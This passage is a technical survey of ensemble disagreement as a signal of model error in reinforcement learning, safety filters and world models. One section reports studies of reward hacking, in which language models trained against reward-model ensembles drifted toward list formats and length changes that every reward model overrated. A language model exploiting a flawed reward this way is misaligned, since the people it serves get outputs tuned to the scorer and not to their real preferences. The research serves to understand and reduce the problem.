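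STEVE's weights don't account for errors that the ensemble members share. Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate this bias, so they ignored it. As a result, STEVE gives a bad target a high weight if the members agree on it.

### Pessimism when no new data can arrive

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Exploiting the model's errors is more dangerous here because no new experience will correct them. Two methods from 2020 made the model pessimistic wherever it was uncertain.

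MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In practice, it treats a pair as unknown if any two ensemble members' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. MOReL then ignores the model's prediction and moves the rollout to an artificial halt state, which it can never leave and where the reward is −κ at every step. The discounted total is −κ/(1 − γ), or −100 when κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the policy learns to avoid unknown pairs. MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

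Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy cannot look much better in this pessimistic model than it really is. If rewards lie between −R and R and the rollouts start from the right states, the overestimate is at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

where α is the largest error the model makes in the probability of any event, over all the known states and actions. The bound grows quickly with the planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01 it is 198R, while the best and worst possible totals are only 200R apart. The proof also assumes that the error really is below α in the known region, which agreement between members doesn't guarantee.

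MOPO, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaces the halt state with a penalty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalized. MOPO keeps using the model's prediction but lowers the predicted reward. Suppose a route earns 1 point on each of ten steps, and two of those steps are uncertain and carry a penalty of 1.5 each. MOPO scores the route at 7 points, while MOReL may end it at the first uncertain step. Yu and colleagues suggest that their softer rule may be an advantage because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

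If u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough, the penalised total is a lower bound on the real total. In their experiments, however, Yu and colleagues computed u from the ensemble members' noise estimates, without measuring disagreement between members. MOPO outperformed earlier model-free offline methods and the same model-based learner without a penalty. That unpenalised learner had already beaten a standard model-free one by a wide margin, so a good part of the improvement came from using a model at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied the approach to real robots, with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

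### How closely the signals follow the model's error

The theory behind these methods requires the model's true error, but in practice designers substitute a proxy of their choice. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six of these proxies on two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. First, they trained models on recordings from one policy and tested them on recordings from others. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty, chose five policies whose rewards the model greatly overestimated, and replayed each predicted step in the true simulator.

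The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the model's squared error.

| Measure | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble's prediction (spread plus noise estimates) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the same prediction | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
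| Largest difference between two members (as in MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate (as in MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Four of the six measures tracked the error well, and the other two were close to useless on the half-cheetah. The best measures combined the spread with the noise estimates. These simulators are deterministic, so the noise estimates must have reflected poor fit, which a gate using only the spread would miss. Abbas and colleagues also had better results when they combined the two uncertainties.

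For the half-cheetah, the correlation fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 once policies had exploited the model. It may be even lower in a system in use, because training a policy against a penalty favours errors the penalty does not capture, and the policies in this test were trained without one.

Lu and colleagues found that errors came in spikes, after which the predictions could return to valid states, rather than simply building up along a rollout. The ensemble measures detected the largest 10% of errors with an AUROC of 0.90. For the largest 1%, the AUROC was 0.93, but the average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was at most 0.27. A gate set to catch these rare spikes would therefore raise mostly false alarms. The measures were worse at detecting inputs far from the recorded data, with an AUROC of at most 0.79 for the farthest 10%. That suits a gate,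 since a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs.

With the standard deviation as the penalty, rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and one setting for all tasks, the average score was 49.0, 43% above MOPO's. Tuning each task separately raised the average to 65.2, and the search chose one of the two combined measures in 9 of 12 cases. Good uncertainty estimates made a large difference to methods that depend on them, but COMBO, which lowers the value function directly and uses no uncertainty estimates, did about as well as the tuned version, averaging 64.1 on the same benchmark.

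### Stopping the rollout

When the robot can still gather experience, short rollouts are commonly started from states it has visited, and the policy is trained on the predicted steps. MBPO, a standard method from 2019, uses the same rollout length from every starting state and increases it on a schedule. Later methods use the ensemble to select which predicted steps to train on.

*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) introduced M2AC, which ranks a batch of predicted steps by uncertainty, discards the most uncertain, and trains the policy on the rest together with real data. A drawback is that it keeps the same share of every batch, even when all the predictions are good or all are bad. M2AC measures uncertainty by how far one ensemble member diverges from the others, a measure that had almost no correlation with error in most of the tests by Lu and colleagues. In a later comparison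 by Frauenknecht and colleagues, M2AC learned much faster than a model-free method, but MBPO with a carefully tuned schedule did about as well as M2AC.

Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced the ranking with a threshold. Their method, MACURA, applies the pairwise divergence already described to each predicted step and ends the rollout once it reaches

κ = (ξ/K) Σ_k û_k

Here û_k is the 95th percentile of the divergence after the first step from real states in training round k, K is the number of rounds so far, and ξ is a factor the engineer tunes. The threshold adjusts to the model as training proceeds. Every rollout ends after at most ten steps, because small errors can build up without any single step crossing the threshold. The fallback is real experience, since the next rollout starts from a recorded state.

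MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks and often ended above the model-free method. Some of this advantage came from the random variation MACURA added to its actions while gathering data, rather than from the gate. The other two model-based methods added no such variation, and without it MACURA did much worse on the humanoid. Changing one part at a time gives better evidence for the gate. On the humanoid, going back to a ranking reduced performance substantially, using M2AC's uncertainty measure made learning diverge, and using a fixed threshold made it unstable.

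Setting the threshold too strictly also destabilised learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the value function overfitted because the remaining data covered too narrow a range. False alarms during training can therefore destabilise learning as well as discard usable examples.

A gate that examines one step at a time has no record of how much error has already built up. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called Infoprop. They treat the model as a noisy channel, in which the true next state is the message and the model's error is the interference. For a single output with noise variance σ² and spread s², a sample from the model leaves the true state uncertain by

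remaining variance = σ²s² / (σ² + s²)

With σ² = 0.30 cm² and s² = 0.044 cm², this is 0.038 cm². It is zero if the members agree completely. Infoprop converts the remaining variance into entropy, a measure of lost information, and ends the rollout under either of two conditions:

- the loss on one step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on real data;
- the total loss since the start exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile.

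If the 1st percentile is 0.1 bits, the budget for a whole rollout is 10 bits, and a rollout that loses 0.5 bits per step uses it up after 20 steps. Infoprop also corrects each predicted state so that the spread doesn't add false randomness to the rollout.

With this accounting, rollouts could run for up to 100 steps, compared with MACURA's limit of ten, and their states stayed closer to those of the real environment. The policies matched or outperformed MACURA's on most tasks, but learning was unstable on the humanoid, probably because the value networks overfitted.

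Infoprop assumes that the members' average has no systematic error and that their noise estimates are not too low. The second assumption matters because the remaining variance can never exceed σ². If the members' noise estimates are low, even strong disagreement adds little to the total.

### Filters that protect the robot itself

More recent work uses disagreement to override actions on the robot. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) start with a world model. This network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts how z changes. They then train a separate ensemble to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.

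The ensemble has to judge the step from one state to the next, because a wrong prediction can look familiar. In one simulated driving example, the training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. That state looked familiar, so checking it alone would not reveal the error. The ensemble members may still disagree about the step, although disagreement in image-based models can miss errors too.

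Seo and colleagues set the limit ε on disagreement u by conformal calibration on held-out runs. They then combine it with a learned safety margin ℓ, which is negative in known failures:

ℓ̃ = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

The constant κ puts the two terms on a common scale. The combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds its limit. From it the filter learns a safety value:

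V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ̃ + γ min{ℓ̃, max_a V(z′)}

where z′ is the next state. The value is negative when even the best available actions would lead to a failure or into uncertain territory. If the task policy's next action would bring the value down to about zero, the filter switches that policy off, and a fallback policy trained to keep the value high takes over. It can therefore act while there is still a way back, which a plain threshold on disagreement cannot ensure. In three vision-based tasks, including a game of Jenga with a real robot arm, the filter prevented failures although the world model had trained on limited data.

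The fallback policy learns inside the same world model, so how well it can escape also depends on that model. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by alternately training the filter and the model. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, uses Infoprop's measure to mark where the model is certain. In simulated rollouts, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and certain, and the rollout ends with a large penalty as soon as it leaves that region.

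Instead of handing control to another policy, this filter makes the smallest correction it can. At each state it draws a boundary through the space of possible actions and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one:

minimise ‖a − π(s)‖ subject to wᵀa ≥ b

Here π(s) is the action the control policy outputs, and w and b define the boundary. If the filter limits push speed to 0.4 m/s and the policy outputs 0.6 m/s, the arm pushes at 0.4 m/s.

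The filtered policy then gathers real data, the model retrains on them, and the certain region grows, so the next filter can be less strict. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, Dyna-SAuR performed at least as well as established safe-learning methods and had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training. The method needs some initial data and a definition of failure. It protects the real system only if the model is accurate everywhere the ensemble marks it as certain.

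## Errors that all members share

A gate based on disagreement can respond only to errors on which the ensemble members differ. These can be a small part of the total error, as a short calculation shows.

### What the spread leaves out

Take the push for which the five members predicted 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.5 cm, and suppose the block actually slides y = 3.1 cm. A member's error is its distance from the ensemble's mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

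μₘ − y = (μₘ − μ̄) + (μ̄ − y)

Squaring the right-hand side produces the two squares and a cross term, 2(μₘ − μ̄)(μ̄ − y). The members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero, so the cross term disappears in the average over members. This leaves

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

On the left is the members' average squared error. On the right are the squared error of their mean and the spread, here with divisor M. The five squared errors are 1.21, 1.00, 1.44, 1.21 and 0.36 cm², which average 1.044 cm². The mean is 1.0 cm too short, so

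1.044 = 1.0 + 0.044

and the spread accounts for about 4% of the members' error. If the block had slid 2.2 cm instead, the members' average squared error would have been 0.054 cm² and the spread would have accounted for 81% of it. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the gate makes the same decision. With the threshold of 0.0625 cm² it keeps the learned predictor, which is right for the 2.2 cm slide and a bad miss for the other.

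Krogh and Vedelsby used this identity to explain why averaging networks works: the mean's squared error is lower than the average member's by exactly the spread. This is a problem for a gate, because the spread measures error that averaging has already removed from the prediction the system uses. Training more members would not help much. The mean of five such predictions has a standard error of about 0.1 cm, so the mean of a thousand members would probably still be close to 2.1 cm, about 1 cm too low.

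The spread can still be a useful signal when shared error grows with it, as in the earlier straight-line fit to held-out pushes, but the identity does not make this likely.

### Sources of shared error

Faulty data affect every member. Suppose the camera that recorded the slides made each one look 5% shorter than it was. Every bootstrap resample would contain the shortened distances, so every member would learn them. Held-out pushes recorded by the same camera would have the same fault, so testing on them would not reveal it, but measuring a few slides with a tape measure would.

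Members of the same design also tend to extrapolate alike. Many networks consist of units whose output is either zero or a straight-line function of their input, so their predictions continue in straight lines far enough beyond the training data. At μ = 0.3, a network that matches the true distance for pushes up to 0.4 m/s and then continues at the slope it has reached predicts a distance of 10.9 cm at 1 m/s, while the true distance is 17.0 cm. The members' slopes will differ somewhat, but none of their predictions will curve upwards as the true relation does.

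A third source is too little capacity, as with the networks that could produce only a straight line. Jiménez and colleagues argue that large networks have little error of this kind, and that another systematic error, which they call estimation bias, deserves more attention. It arises when a network could represent the true relation but learns a simpler one, because the data are limited and training includes measures against memorising noise. Members trained in the same way all tend towards the same simpler function.

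Ordinary ensembles also understate the remaining, non-systematic part of the error. To show this, Jiménez and colleagues made 20 artificial datasets and trained ten networks on each, which let them measure how much predictions vary with the data and the seed. Bootstrap ensembles understated this variation too, because a resample can contain only examples already in the dataset. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

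Members that start from one pretrained network can inherit its errors. The three fine-tuned copies that de Jong and colleagues tested disagreed very little. The evidence from reward models for language models is more detailed.

### When more of the same data cannot help

People often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a case where this definition fails. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result. Each input is 0 or 1. The label for input 1 is always the hidden result, while each label for input 0 is a new coin toss unrelated to the hidden one. All the training examples have input 0, and the task is to predict the label for input 1.

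The one bit of uncertainty here is all epistemic under the usual mutual-information measure, since anyone who had seen the hidden coin could predict the label with certainty. A million more examples with input 0 would not reduce the uncertainty, but a single example with input 1 would remove it. A robot is in a similar position if it has thousands of recorded pushes on a bare floor and must push a block across a mat that nobody has tested.

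Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data come from. Uncertainty falls slowly when relevant examples are rare. If one example in a thousand has input 1, the expected uncertainty is still 0.90 bits after 100 examples and 0.37 bits after 1,000. Irrelevant data can even increase uncertainty slightly. In a version with continuous inputs, the uncertainty about the target rose from 0.0115 nats with two ordinary examples to 0.0145 nats with 32 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

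Young proves two theorems about an ensemble's output in such cases, one for training that leads every member to the same prediction and one for training that leaves many solutions open.

The first theorem concerns predictors trained on many simulated problems, each with its own hidden coin. It assumes that:

- some network of the chosen design gives the best prediction possible from the available data, and no other prediction has an equally low average loss;
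- with enough training, every seed leads to that prediction;
- the measure of disagreement is bounded, has no sudden jumps, and is zero when the members agree.

Disagreement then falls toward zero as training continues, while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. For input 1, the prediction with the lowest average loss is a 50% chance of heads, so every well-trained member gives 50%. An ensemble that represented the epistemic uncertainty correctly would instead have half its members predict heads and half tails. Young tested this with eight small networks on a version in which the label matched the hidden coin only 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end.

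The second theorem concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, which fit noise-free data exactly. Their starting weights are random with variance α², a setting the engineer chooses. After training, the spread at input x is

V(x) = α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so they keep their random starting values.

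Suppose a model predicts the slide as w₁ × speed + w₂ × redness, and no block in the training data has any red on it. Training fits w₁ but leaves w₂ at its initial value. For a stationary block with a redness of 1, the members' predictions have a variance of α². With the same data and the same block, the gate keeps the learned predictor if α is 0.1 cm (a variance of 0.01 cm²) and switches to the fallback if α is 1 cm (a variance of 1 cm²).

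An exact Bayesian calculation uses τ², the plausible variance of the true weights, in place of α², so the ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be large or small. In Young's simulations, with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula's median error was 1.9%. The ensemble variance equalled the Bayesian variance only when α equalled τ.

Neither theorem applies directly to a deep ensemble trained on one dataset, because its networks are not linear and different seeds seldom all reach the same solution. Young places practical ensembles between the two cases because engineers stop training early and tune the size of the initial weights.

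The second theorem is also less of a problem for a gate than for other uses of the spread. In this linear case, the spread ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian variance, so a threshold fitted to that ensemble's errors can compensate for the wrong scale, though one copied from an ensemble with a different α cannot. In the first case, no threshold helps, because the spread is zero everywhere and doesn't rank the inputs.

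### Collapse in wide and long-trained networks

Several experiments have found that disagreement shrinks in practice. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and compared the groups' average predictions. Larger groups disagreed less, as averages of larger samples must. As the groups grew, their disagreement also gradually became less useful for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers.

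Kirsch suggests that a wide network also averages internally, because each layer sums the outputs of many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, the networks disagreed less as they became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. They also disagreed less on unfamiliar pictures of clothing and house numbers. These results fit Kirsch's explanation, but Kirsch acknowledges that others are possible.

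Wider networks disagreed less on all inputs, but their disagreement separated digits from clothing slightly better. An engineer who switches to wider networks and keeps the old threshold would get more misses, but could avoid some of them by resetting the threshold. This may not hold for harder images, since Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at detection.

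Long training can have the same effect when members share most of their weights. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, trained networks with 100 separate final layers on a shared base. On CIFAR-10, the final layers' predictions differed at first but became nearly identical with extended training. This did not happen in every experiment, and it is weak evidence about members that share no weights.

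### Graph neural networks

Fully separate networks can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports this for graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms of a molecule or the sensors on a road network. Each layer combines an item's data with those of its neighbours. Vieira and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and measured how much more probability the ensemble gave to the true outcomes than a single network did.

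In earlier work on images, the ensemble's gain over a single network was about 20%. For graphs, it was below 1% in classification and typically about 5%, and at most about 14%, when the networks predicted quantities. Vieira and colleagues then chose test items from much more densely linked parts of two of the graphs, which made prediction considerably harder. On one dataset, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but the gain over a single network stayed below 3%. On the other dataset, the gain stayed below 1%.

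The spread made up a small part of the total uncertainty. In the regression tasks it was well below the average noise estimate, whereas an earlier study of images had found it about five times as large. To find the source of the small gains, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean with the noise estimate of one randomly chosen member, leaving out the spread. On two of three regression datasets, this did almost as well as the full ensemble, so most of the benefit there came from a more accurate mean.

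The worst failure was on a road network where the task was to estimate traffic speeds between sensors. The ensemble's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for predicting the same distribution at every location and 0.98 for a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The ensemble's spread was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at the sensors, where the true speeds were known.

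Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothing. Every member fits the labelled items, so the members' deviations from their mean are close to zero there. Mixing neighbours' data makes predictions similar for neighbouring items, so the deviations can grow only slowly between labelled items. If the members fit the labels exactly, the total variance over all items obeys

V_total ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

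The roughness of a set of predictions is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions for linked items. In the formula, ρ is a limit on the members' average roughness, E_min is the lowest roughness of any predictions that fit the labels, and λ is small when some items are poorly connected to labelled ones. In a chain of three items with labels at both ends, moving the middle prediction by e from its smoothest value adds 2e² to the roughness, so λ is 2. If ρ exceeds E_min by 0.02, the variance of the members' predictions for the middle item is at most 0.01, however wrong their shared prediction is.

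Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which shows that the members had different weights even though they made nearly the same predictions. The bound covers predictions for individual items, not for whole graphs such as molecules, and it doesn't describe how training proceeds. Likelihood also depends on the size of the spread, while a gate with its own threshold depends only on the ranking. The ranking is also a concern on the road network, because a spread that rises where the answer is known would make a gate switch in the wrong places.

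### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors matter most when a search tends to find them, as happens when a planner uses a learned model of the environment. This also happens with language models. Developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

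Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Helping or Herding?* whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five language models on general text, varying only the random seed. They then trained each one five times on the same human judgements, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

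Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that differed in it. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a post, and a single reward model or an ensemble selected one. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining, and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same human judgements as the models it was evaluating, so they repeated the comparison with a separate language model as judge, and ensembles again did better than single reward models.

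Another rule tested was to subtract the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, which penalises disagreement much as the planning methods do. This did slightly better than the plain mean for smaller reward models on the summaries, but in general the plain mean matched or nearly matched every other rule. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging the scores, and accounting for their spread added little.

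Some errors persisted in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against the reward models, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error. All members gave these outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs into regions where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong way.

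*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. It assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one training procedure and that the language model is trained optimally on their average score. As the number of reward models, n, grows, the result approaches that of training on the procedure's mean score, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The ensemble therefore removes reward hacking in the limit if the mean score is correct, but the language model learns any bias in the mean, however many reward models there are.

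A shared error does more harm when the training is stronger. In this theory, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its probability, relative to correctly scored answers, by e^(1/λ), where λ is the penalty for departing from the original language model. The factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 0.25.

Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several designs, including reward models that share everything except a final layer, reward models that differ in small added sets of weights, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. It cites a comparison in which the added sets of weights worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers. But ensembles whose members were built on one pretrained network did less well in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues.

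### The case for ensembles

Despite these failures, separately trained networks remain a strong baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "gold standard" in their survey. Kirsch cites earlier comparisons in which deep ensembles did better than more complicated Bayesian approximations on many tasks, including recognising unfamiliar inputs and deciding which predictions to reject, which is close to what a gate does. One comparison, by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues in 2019, tested the methods on data that differed from the training set.

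This is good evidence for choosing an ensemble over another approximation, but weaker evidence that the ensemble's spread reveals shared errors. The other methods usually train on the same data with similar networks, so they make many of the same errors. The ensemble's more accurate average prediction can also raise its scores by itself, as it does with risk-coverage curves.

More varied members can turn some shared error into spread. Suppose the engineer replaces the last two of the five networks with networks of another design, and these predict 3.0 and 3.4 cm for the block that slides 3.1 cm. The mean rises from 2.1 to 2.48 cm, and the identity becomes

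0.750 = 0.384 + 0.366

The spread now accounts for 49% of the members' error instead of 4%. Computed with divisor M − 1, the spread is 0.457 cm², so the gate switches to the fallback. The prediction has also improved, but only because the new design is more accurate here. If the first three networks had been right, the two new ones would have made the average worse and caused an unnecessary switch.

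Disagreement obtained in other ways may not help. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by choosing which weights each would use. The extracted networks reproduced most of the disagreement found among ten separately trained wide networks, but when judged by the entropy of their average prediction, they were worse than the original wide network at recognising pictures of clothing.

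Changing the members' design or seed cannot correct for a camera that shortens every distance, or reveal how a block slides on an untested mat. Jiménez and colleagues recommend measuring systematic error separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. For the block, an engineer could group the held-out pushes by speed and average the signed errors in each group. If the slides at one speed are on average 1 cm longer than predicted, the members share an error there, even if their spread is tiny. The engineer can then correct the prediction or use the formula for those pushes, and has to repeat the check whenever the floor may have changed.

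## Changes in the world that the spread does not register

Held-out pushes reveal a shared error only if the floor has not changed since the robot recorded them. Suppose five members predict slides of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 cm for a push at 0.5 m/s. Their mean is correct for the dry floor, and their spread of 0.025 cm² is well below the threshold of 0.0625 cm². Then someone waxes the floor, and the block slides 8.5 cm. The squared error rises from about zero to 18.5 cm², but the spread stays at 0.025 cm² because it depends only on the input and the members' weights, which the wax does not change.

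Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ε-WM* that models such as PETS, which predict from the current state alone, cannot detect a change in the dynamics. Ensemble members that receive several recent images have a better chance. If a surface has been waxed, for example, a block that is still gliding when it should have stopped is in a different place in each image. The members' spread can respond to the wax if the images show its effect and the members use that part of the images.

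### A slippery floor in simulation

Khan and Šiljak tested this with DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder, a pretrained network whose weights no longer change. The encoder turns each camera frame into a latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the robot's actions. Khan and Šiljak trained three versions of the second network, each on a bootstrapped set of 4,000 recorded episodes of a simulated robot pushing a T-shaped block.

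An error in a latent state has no physical unit. Khan and Šiljak therefore trained a *probe*, a small network that estimates the block's position from a latent state. The distance between the probe's estimate for a predicted latent state and the block's true position in the simulator gives the error in pixels. The frame is 512 pixels wide, and the block is 120 pixels across.

The test for each change in conditions used 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but conditions changed partway through one of them. The ensemble members predicted one step ahead from real frames, so that a visible change could reach their input. The table shows how many times larger each quantity was with the change than without it.

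| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove of 80 pixels, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

Disagreement fell on the slippery floor and rose most under the new lighting, which did not affect the block. The 1.04 comes from the probe, which was slightly less accurate on the relit images. With a threshold that 5% of unchanged rollouts exceed, a gate would have flagged only 2% of the slippery-floor rollouts.

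The shove is weaker evidence than the slippery floor. It happens after the last frame in the members' input, so their predictions are the same with or without it, and the ratio of their disagreement to its normal value has to be 1.00. Two steps later, when the input included the displaced block, the ratio was 0.74. But the members may predict well from the block's new position, in which case low disagreement would be correct. The slippery floor is a fairer test because it lasts and the frames show the block sliding.

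Disagreement also tended to be higher when the block moved more, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, which should have raised disagreement there. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement fell in all five groups, to between 0.55 and 0.86 times its normal value. The same check showed that movement accounted for most of the fall in disagreement at higher contact friction, so they don't count that result as evidence.

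The standard tests of uncertainty under changed conditions shift the inputs, either by corrupting the images or by moving to a new city or season. Ensembles do well in such tests, including the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, but those results are little evidence about changes like a waxed floor, which alters the result of an action without altering the inputs.

### Motion that the members did not use

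The spread may miss such changes because the encoder loses the relevant information. To check this, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier on the same three encoded frames that the members received. It distinguished slippery-floor frames from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder kept at least some of the information. They did not rule out that the classifier relied on where the block ended up instead of how it slid.

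They then replaced the two earlier frames in the members' input with either copies of the current frame, which removed all motion, or frames from another rollout. The current frame and the actions stayed real. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels and turned 17 degrees over the three real frames, so the copies removed a good deal of information.

Even so, removing the motion hardly affected the predictions. The error in the latent state rose by 1.7% to 2.8% for the three members and fell by 2.5% for the fully trained network that DINO-WM's developers released. Using frames from another rollout raised the error by 6% to 65% across the networks and both floors. The networks therefore used the earlier frames, but made almost no use of how the block had moved between them.

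Khan and Šiljak trace this to the training data, which had a single level of friction. The block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action almost determined the next frame. A network could fit these data well without using the block's motion.

Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more diverse ensemble to help, because different seeds or prior functions change how members extrapolate from the information they use. If no member uses the block's motion, which would reveal the wax, that motion has no effect on any prediction, however much the members differ in other ways. The argument is strong for networks of this design trained on these data, but Khan and Šiljak have not tested a more diverse ensemble. A member whose design or training made it use the motion could well disagree with the others.

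Other experiments support this explanation. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that latent states learned from images encode positions accurately but velocities much less accurately. When they gave the true velocities to one image-based model of a cart with a pole, agreement between predicted and actual latent states after ten steps rose from 30% to 81%. Agreement did not improve in another model, DreamerV3, so missing velocity is only part of the problem.

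A network's predictions can respond to changes in physics if the physics varied during training. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulated objects that looked identical but slowed down at different rates. In one model, the predicted glides became shorter as drag increased, with an effect 1.04 times the true size. In another, a probe could estimate drag almost perfectly from the latent state, yet the predicted glides became longer as drag increased. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, an engineer therefore has to change that quantity and check the predictions, because a probe can find it in the latent state even when the predictions don't use it correctly.

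One limit of Khan and Šiljak's study is that its ensemble members had about 5% of the released network's training steps and more than twice its error on held-out data. The motion result also held for the released network, but disagreement can't be measured with a single network. The confidence intervals account for the choice of rollouts but not the choice of members, and running 200 rollouts doesn't average out the noise from having only three members. In a smaller set of 30 rollouts, every pair of members showed a similar drop in disagreement on the slippery floor, which is reassuring, although any two pairs share a member. The study also covers only one task, one encoder and one simulator with no randomness.

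### Long rollouts from images

On familiar data, ensemble disagreement was a useful signal for one-step predictions. Khan and Šiljak measured a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and physical error, and disagreement identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. But a planner needs longer rollouts, and the correlation had dropped to 0.22 by step 15.

A correlation calculated over all steps together would look better than this, because error and disagreement both grow as a rollout gets longer. Khan and Šiljak found that the step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did, so in this setting limiting the length of rollouts might work about as well as a gate based on the spread.

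In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in recurrent world models, which update a running summary of past images and actions. The researchers added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state, and ran 50-step rollouts on four simulated control tasks. Some rollouts started from familiar states and others from the states where the networks disagreed most. The researchers measured physical error by decoding the predicted body positions and comparing them with the positions in a simulation of the same actions.

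Ensemble disagreement stayed low from familiar starting states, even as the physical error grew. From unfamiliar ones, it started high but soon fell to the same level while the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a tendency of predicted states to drift towards regions that the training data cover well.

Suppose the real block is near the edge of the table, but the rollout has drifted to a state where the block is in the middle, where the robot recorded thousands of pushes. The ensemble members agree on what happens next to a block in the middle, and they may be right. Their spread measures uncertainty about the next step from the imagined state, not the distance between the imagined state and the real one. A gate that stops a rollout when the spread first gets high could still catch rollouts that start in unfamiliar states, but it would miss slow drift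 in rollouts that start in familiar ones.

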